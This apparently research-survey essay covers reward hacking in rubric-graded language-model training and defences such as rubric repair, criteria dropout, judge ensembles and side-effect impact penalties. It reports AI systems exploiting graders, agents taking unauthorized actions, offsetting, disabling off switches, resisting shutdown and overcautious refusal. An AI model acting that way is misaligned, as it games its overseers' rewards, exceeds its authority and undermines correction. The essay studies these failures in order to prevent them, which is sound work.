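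To keep the list short, the system removes any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, then keeps only the remaining ones on which the answers differ most. That suits training, because a criterion that every answer passes can't distinguish between them. But a guardrail that every answer passes may still be preventing an exploit, and removing it could let the exploit return until GPT-4.1 writes the criterion again. The system never removes the criteria written before training.

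Without the added criteria, the model's average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. This suggests that the additions remained useful, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from blocking exploits and how much from rewarding newly discovered facts. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't necessarily mean better benchmark results. The benchmarks also use rubrics, so they could miss the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found only when they removed the rubric.

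### Repairing criteria before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for exploits in a rubric before training begins, as other teams did with test environments. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. A separate judge confirms the flaw, and a repairing model edits the rubric. They keep the edit only if the flawed answer loses credit and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that put Paris in Asia got full marks.

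The reward is the fraction of criteria that the answer meets. The researchers tested the rubrics by scoring pairs of answers in which one was better. Rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for rubrics from the best competing method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria grew only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

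Accuracy was lower, at 71.7%, when the attacker described possible flaws without writing out the flawed answers, perhaps because some repairs penalized good answers. Models trained with the repaired rubrics as rewards came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or formatting, so padding probably doesn't explain their lead.

An attack counts only if the flawed answer gets full marks. The process therefore excludes answers that miss an important criterion but make up the points elsewhere, although models used such answers to exploit the weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Accuracy also levelled off after several rounds, but as with the test environments, this doesn't show that few exploits were left.

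### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the criteria as they are and change which ones count. At each training step, they randomly drop a fraction of a prompt's criteria and calculate the reward from the rest:

R = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

Here mₖ is 1 if criterion k counts at that step and 0 otherwise. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. A list of 26 criteria has more than ten million possible halves, so the model will hardly ever train on the same half twice.

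They also measured how far the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the training reward, diverged from those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. If Claude were simply stricter, the gap would have stayed about the same.

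The table compares three settings for this model and a science model of the same size. The late scores and gaps are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak score from Claude | Medicine, late score | Medicine, late gap | Science, peak score from Claude | Science, late score | Science, late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 |
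| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.7 | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. By step 600, the science model had lost 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In the medical test, dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover a good answer. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers was worse still. These comparisons rest on one training run per setting.

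Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a group half the time, which improved results for every model size.

Randomly dropping criteria leaves the relative pressure on each one unchanged on average. Yang and colleagues suggest that it slows the learning of narrow tricks by adding the most noise to the reward for answers that score better because of a single criterion, but they haven't shown that this is how it works. Dropout gives the judge no new information, so it can't correct mistakes or fill omissions in the list of criteria. It is closer to limiting the search than to improving the list, and a developer could combine it with either way of improving the criteria.

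### Several judges with the same blind spot

Another remedy is to use several judges, which researchers tried with reward models before rubrics became common. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models for each of three tasks by pretraining five copies of a language model from different random seeds and fine-tuning each copy five times. They combined the reward models in groups of five, for example by taking the median score, or the average minus the standard deviation, which penalizes answers the models disagree about.

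Groups of reward models that differed in pretraining resisted exploitation better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. Exploitation continued because all five models sometimes made the same error. Training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, training for summary quality made them too long, and chat models overused stock formats.

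Language models that serve as judges also share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth using

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes.

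Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. But adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the panel from 1.88 effective votes to 3.83, even though the added judges were less accurate. Judges shared fewer errors across the two groups than within each group.

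Shared errors matter even more when a model trains against the judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Averaging the scores of many judges reduces noise and independent biases, but not a bias the judges share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against a growing ensemble with a shared bias converges on the behaviour the biased average favours.

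Adding guardrails helps less when they miss the same degenerate solutions. Suppose each of three guardrails misses 10% of degenerate solutions. If their misses are independent, all three miss only one in a thousand, but if they miss the same solutions, they still miss one in ten. Adding a hundred more guardrails that miss those same solutions would not lower that rate, while adding one independent guardrail that misses 30% would lower it to 3%. Some shared errors can be found without knowing the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) detects them by counting the contradictions that models have in common, but this method cannot detect a shared error that is internally consistent.

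### Checking a measurement or rewarding it

How far a developer can trust a guardrail also depends on how she uses it. Yu and colleagues observe that a judge's mistakes only add noise when it grades a fixed set of answers, but every systematic mistake becomes an incentive when its verdicts serve as the training reward. An imperfect judge can therefore be adequate for checking a finished model but unsafe for training one.

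Using separate metrics for training and evaluation isn't always enough. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one reward model guided training and another, fine-tuned on different data, measured the results. The two scores diverged as training moved the model further from its starting point, so the second reward model revealed some exploitation. But both reward models had the same pretraining data, so shared errors may have hidden the rest. A separate check is most useful when its errors are also independent of the reward's.

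A pass/fail gate falls somewhere between a check and a reward. It is under less optimization pressure than the target metric because passing by a wider margin brings no extra reward. But an agent that sees each result and retries until something passes is still optimizing against the gate.

Mahmoud and colleagues use a measurement that works only as a check. They have the model answer questions with the criteria in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the criteria. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In the medical run with the weak judge, the gap was smallest at step 250, when the panel's score peaked, while the training reward continued to rise. A developer could have stopped there without running the panel. If she had instead rewarded the model for a smaller gap, it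 could have closed the gap by learning to ignore the criteria when it saw them.

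## Whether one general penalty on side effects can replace the list

Rubrics, gates and patched checkers protect only what somebody thought to list. Researchers who study agents' side effects have tried to avoid needing such a list by penalizing any unnecessary change to the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding every unlisted attribute constant would require a penalty of this kind. If such a penalty worked, a developer could describe the task without listing everything the agent should leave unchanged.

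### Why side effects resist listing

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalize that, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and she can't foresee every such accident.

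In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a similar difficulty in AI, now known as the *frame problem*. To describe an action fully in logic, a programmer must specify what it changes and everything it leaves alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that preventing side effects poses the same challenge, because the designer must consider everything the agent should leave alone.

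Amodei and colleagues still saw reason to hope that a solution for one task would carry over to others, because knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning.

Side effects are now a practical problem for language-model agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something the user hadn't authorized, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% on the others. Even among models with comparable success rates, the rate of unauthorized actions differed by a factor of 4.7. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this kind of failure in coding agents "harmful success" and warns that users may overlook the harm because the agent finished the task.

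### Two ways to measure impact

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most impact measures in one form:

reward = task reward − λ × d(s, s′)

Here, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with, d measures how far apart they are, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The designer has to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the weight.

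*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measures how much harder it has become for the agent to bring about other states:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The sum covers every state x, and |S| is the number of states. In a predictable world, R(s, x) equals γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to x and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the agent can't get from s to x, R is zero. The relative reachability penalty grows with each vase the agent breaks, whereas a penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline would be the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

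*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses a set of n auxiliary goals that may have nothing to do with the task:

d(s, s′) = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

Vᵢ(s) is the most reward the agent could expect from state s if it pursued goal i from then on. An agent that breaks factory equipment becomes worse at many goals, so the formula penalizes it even if none of those goals involves equipment. The formula also penalizes gains in ability, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better at most goals but harder to correct.

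### A vase on a conveyor belt

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a vase rides a conveyor belt towards a drop, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. In a simplified version, the vase is on the belt, on the floor or in pieces. At each step the agent can lift the vase off the belt, put it back or do nothing. A vase on the belt breaks if the agent does nothing for one step. γ is 0.9.

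If the agent moves the vase from the belt to the floor, it can put the vase back on the belt in one step, and the vase can be broken one step later. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would already be broken. Relative reachability therefore gives the rescue a small penalty of (1 − 0.81) / 3 ≈ 0.06, because the broken state is now two steps away instead of zero.

To calculate the attainable utility penalty, suppose one auxiliary goal awards a point for every step the vase spends on the floor, and another awards a point for every step it spends in pieces. The goals are worth 10 and 8.1 with the vase on the floor, and 0 and 10 with the vase in pieces. The penalty for the rescue is the average of the two differences, (10 + 1.9) / 2 = 5.95.

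| Baseline state | Relative reachability, vase on floor | Relative reachability, vase in pieces | Attainable utility, vase on floor | Attainable utility, vase in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the belt, as at the start | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 5.00 |
| In pieces, as if the agent had never acted | 0.06 | 0 | 5.95 | 0 |

Under the second row, the agent has a reason to undo the good it was asked to do, because it incurs the penalty at every step while the vase is intact. Over 20 steps, the relative reachability penalty totals 1.27 if the agent leaves the vase on the floor and 0.10 if it puts the vase straight back on the belt. For attainable utility, the totals are 119 and 11. The agent therefore does best to collect its reward and then let the vase break, which researchers call *offsetting*.

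This happened in the experiments, where the penalty caused the damage it was meant to prevent. On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 is offsetting, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while one with discounted relative reachability and this baseline scored 0.

### What to compare the world with

The *inaction* baseline compares the world with one in which the agent never acted. Turner and colleagues proposed a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is then penalized once, when it lifts the vase. Leaving the vase on the floor afterward adds no penalty, because doing nothing is the baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' vase test, every distance measure worked with this baseline.

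The *starting state* baseline also worked there, but it failed in a test that takes place in a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer, and once he eats it, the world can't return to its starting state. With either relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop him from eating it.

Stepwise inaction has its own problems. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The penalty covers predicted effects, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. At the next step, the baseline is doing nothing with the door already open, which also breaks the vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. This is the same change of baseline that removed the incentive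 to put the first vase back on the belt.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that a good baseline must allow an agent to undo what it did on the way to its goal but not the consequences of the goal itself. Designing such a baseline requires knowing which consequences the task was meant to produce. In a later proposal, Krakovna and colleagues use the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that a large enough reward could make the agent ignore other damage and resist being switched off, and that some tasks have no finished state.

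They also disagree about whether the baseline must be safe. Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what would happen by default, since bad outcomes that would happen anyway aren't the agent's doing. Lindner and colleagues want it to be safe, because doing nothing while driving on a highway would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had earlier noted the related problem that if doing nothing always leads to a crash, an agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. When a system is already in charge of something, the default depends on what the system does, so the requirement for a safe baseline seems hard to avoid.

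Later methods still depend on this choice. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses stepwise inaction to avoid penalizing the same action repeatedly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm, measured against a reference action that a designer can specify directly or derive from a baseline policy.

### Random goals that protected unnamed things

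The best evidence that a general penalty can replace a list comes from Turner and colleagues, who tested an agent with random auxiliary goals in five small grid worlds. Each world had one possible side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling an off switch. The auxiliary goals assigned random rewards to states, and the designers never told the agent which side effect to avoid.

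With stepwise inaction and a model for predicting delayed effects, attainable utility preservation got the best outcome in all five worlds. Relative reachability failed in the conveyor belt and off switch worlds. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass too if it used stepwise inaction and penalized gains as well as losses, so the result is better evidence for those choices than for the auxiliary goals.

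The experiments used 30 random goals by default, but five were enough in the crate world. This can happen because many goals depend on the same things. Once the crate is stuck in a corner, every state with the crate somewhere else is out of reach, and even random goals give some of those states high rewards. If abilities were unrelated, designers would probably need a huge number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate.

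Krakovna and colleagues (2020) also used goals that nobody had selected. They rewarded an agent for remaining able to reach possible future states, each equally likely to become its next goal. In the three worlds where they could compute this reward exactly, the agent avoided every side effect. It avoided them less reliably when a neural network estimated the reward. In a puzzle with three boxes, it then left an average of 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 without the reward.

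### What happened in SafeLife

These worlds were tiny. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or for removing red ones. Fragile green patterns lie nearby and don't affect its reward. The safety score measures how much these patterns differ from how they would have developed without the agent.

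The designers did not want developers to train agents directly on this measure, because they were testing whether an agent could avoid damage that nobody had described to it. They tried a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. In one task, the agent had to remove red patterns while generators kept producing yellow ones at random.

| Penalty weight | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
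|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Random variation alone would produce a disturbance of about 0.1. At a weight of 0.5, the agent damaged the green patterns slightly less but destroyed the new yellow patterns to keep the board close to its starting state. The safety score counts only the green patterns, so it improved. Yellow patterns can grow back, and the designers deliberately treat them as less important, but the result still shows that a penalty can shift damage to something the score doesn't count.

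Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife with just one auxiliary goal. They had an agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view of the board into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to raise that number. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then usually 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

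| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with random growth | 39% | 111% |

The penalty reduced damage in all four tasks, although nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered. An agent penalized for every changed cell did even less damage in the second and third tasks but earned less reward, and in the fourth task it usually earned none.

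The results depended on the levels and on the auxiliary goal. In a separate test of the first task, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned goal with a random function of the board, side effects fell by 48% in the fourth task but only slightly in the others. Additional auxiliary goals had helped in the small grid worlds, but here four or eight worked worse than one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

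Random goals can therefore protect things nobody named, but the experiments don't show how widely that protection extends. Turner and colleagues scored only damage to green cells and tested most agents on the same levels the agents had trained on.

### Where the list comes back

A penalty that doesn't mention vases still depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on the description. Too detailed a description can also paralyse an agent. If it includes every air molecule, every action looks like a large change, because even one step alters the molecules' paths. A designer who leaves out the molecules has to decide which other details to leave out, and the penalty won't protect anything she omits.

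The penalty also has to distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant to maximize production and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases 10 kilograms of oxygen an hour and another releases 2 kilograms of poison, and both are equally productive. The system will choose the reaction that releases poison. A heavier penalty might make it shut down the plant but would never make it choose the one that releases oxygen. The designer could give each chemical its own weight, but those weights would be another list of the kind the general penalty was meant to replace.

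Choosing auxiliary goals raises a similar problem, because these goals measure what the agent can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that they protect the agent's options instead of other people's. If a robot puts someone's keys on a high shelf that it can easily reach, it loses almost none of its abilities, but the owner can't get into the house. Random goals can protect people indirectly when the agent's goals depend on those people. To protect what people can do, a designer must specify whose abilities count.

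Choosing the penalty's weight can also depend on the designer's knowledge of specific harms. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept whichever performed best on a measure that included the side effect and was hidden from the agent. A developer who didn't know the side effect couldn't have chosen the weight that way. Their 2020 method avoids this by using the highest weight at which the agent still does its task. Turner and colleagues likewise suggest starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent is useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good weights can be narrow, so a single reduction could cause an agent that had been doing nothing to start doing damage.

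Some recent methods make the list explicit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a version of attainable utility preservation as one of five ranked objectives, which also include truthfulness and deference to people. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with chosen overseers that can each assess a different concern, such as safety or whether an action exceeds the task. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels that tell agents whether a software tool is read-only or destructive, for example, but these labels are only advisory.

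These lists are still shorter and more general than a list of every breakable object. A rule such as "Don't reduce your ability to pursue other goals" covers vases, crates and factory machines without naming any of them.

However, the agent still needs information about what is worth protecting. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a reward function is safe only if it contains a great deal of information about what people want. Random goals contain no such information. Much of the useful information in an impact measure probably comes from the baseline, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. For example, a vase is usually on a shelf because somebody wants it there. But assuming that the existing arrangement suits people also makes an agent less likely to change things they would like changed.

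### Penalizing drift from the original model

In language model training, the nearest equivalent to a general penalty on side effects is the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which takes the original model as the baseline and penalizes drift from it. Amodei and colleagues similarly suggested that robots start from a policy known to be safe and improve on it.

The five invented models from the opening example show what this penalty can protect. Suppose each percentage is the chance that any one request of that type gets that kind of reply, and that replies of the same kind don't otherwise differ between models. The starting model refuses 5% of harmless requests, gives vague answers to another 5% and usefully answers the rest. A model's score is the share of harmful requests it refuses minus β times its average drift over equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

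| Model | Drift on harmful requests | Drift on harmless requests | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.5 | Score, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Refuses everything | 0.51 | 3.00 | 0.82 | 0.12 | −4.26 |
| Overcautious | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.79 | −0.18 |
| Careful | 0.23 | 0.004 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Empty replies | 0.46 | 2.29 | 0.85 | 0.30 | −3.13 |

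The model with empty replies, which won under every scoring rule in the opening example, now loses to the careful model at all three weights, even though there is still no metric for usefulness. The original model rarely gave vague answers to harmless requests, so a model that nearly always does has drifted far from it.

The careful model scores highest only if the penalty's weight, β, is between about 0.33 and 2.6. Below that range the overcautious model scores highest, and above it, leaving the original model unchanged does. The penalty also discourages fixing the original model's faults, since learning to refuse more harmful requests counts as drift too.

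The choice of requests matters just as much. If the developer measured drift only on harmful requests, a model that matched the careful one on those but was useless on all others would get the same score. She therefore has to include the kinds of request where she wants the model to stay the same, though she doesn't have to list the ways a reply can go wrong. Even then, heavy-tailed errors in the score can make extreme replies worthwhile with almost no drift.

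Developers can also penalize changes to a model's internal parameters. *SafeAdapt* (2026) tested elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. In two small games, agents trained this way on a new task no longer acted safely in some critical situations from the old task. Another method kept agents safe in every critical situation by allowing only changes that it could certify as safe in advance. That method requires a definition of safe behaviour in those situations.
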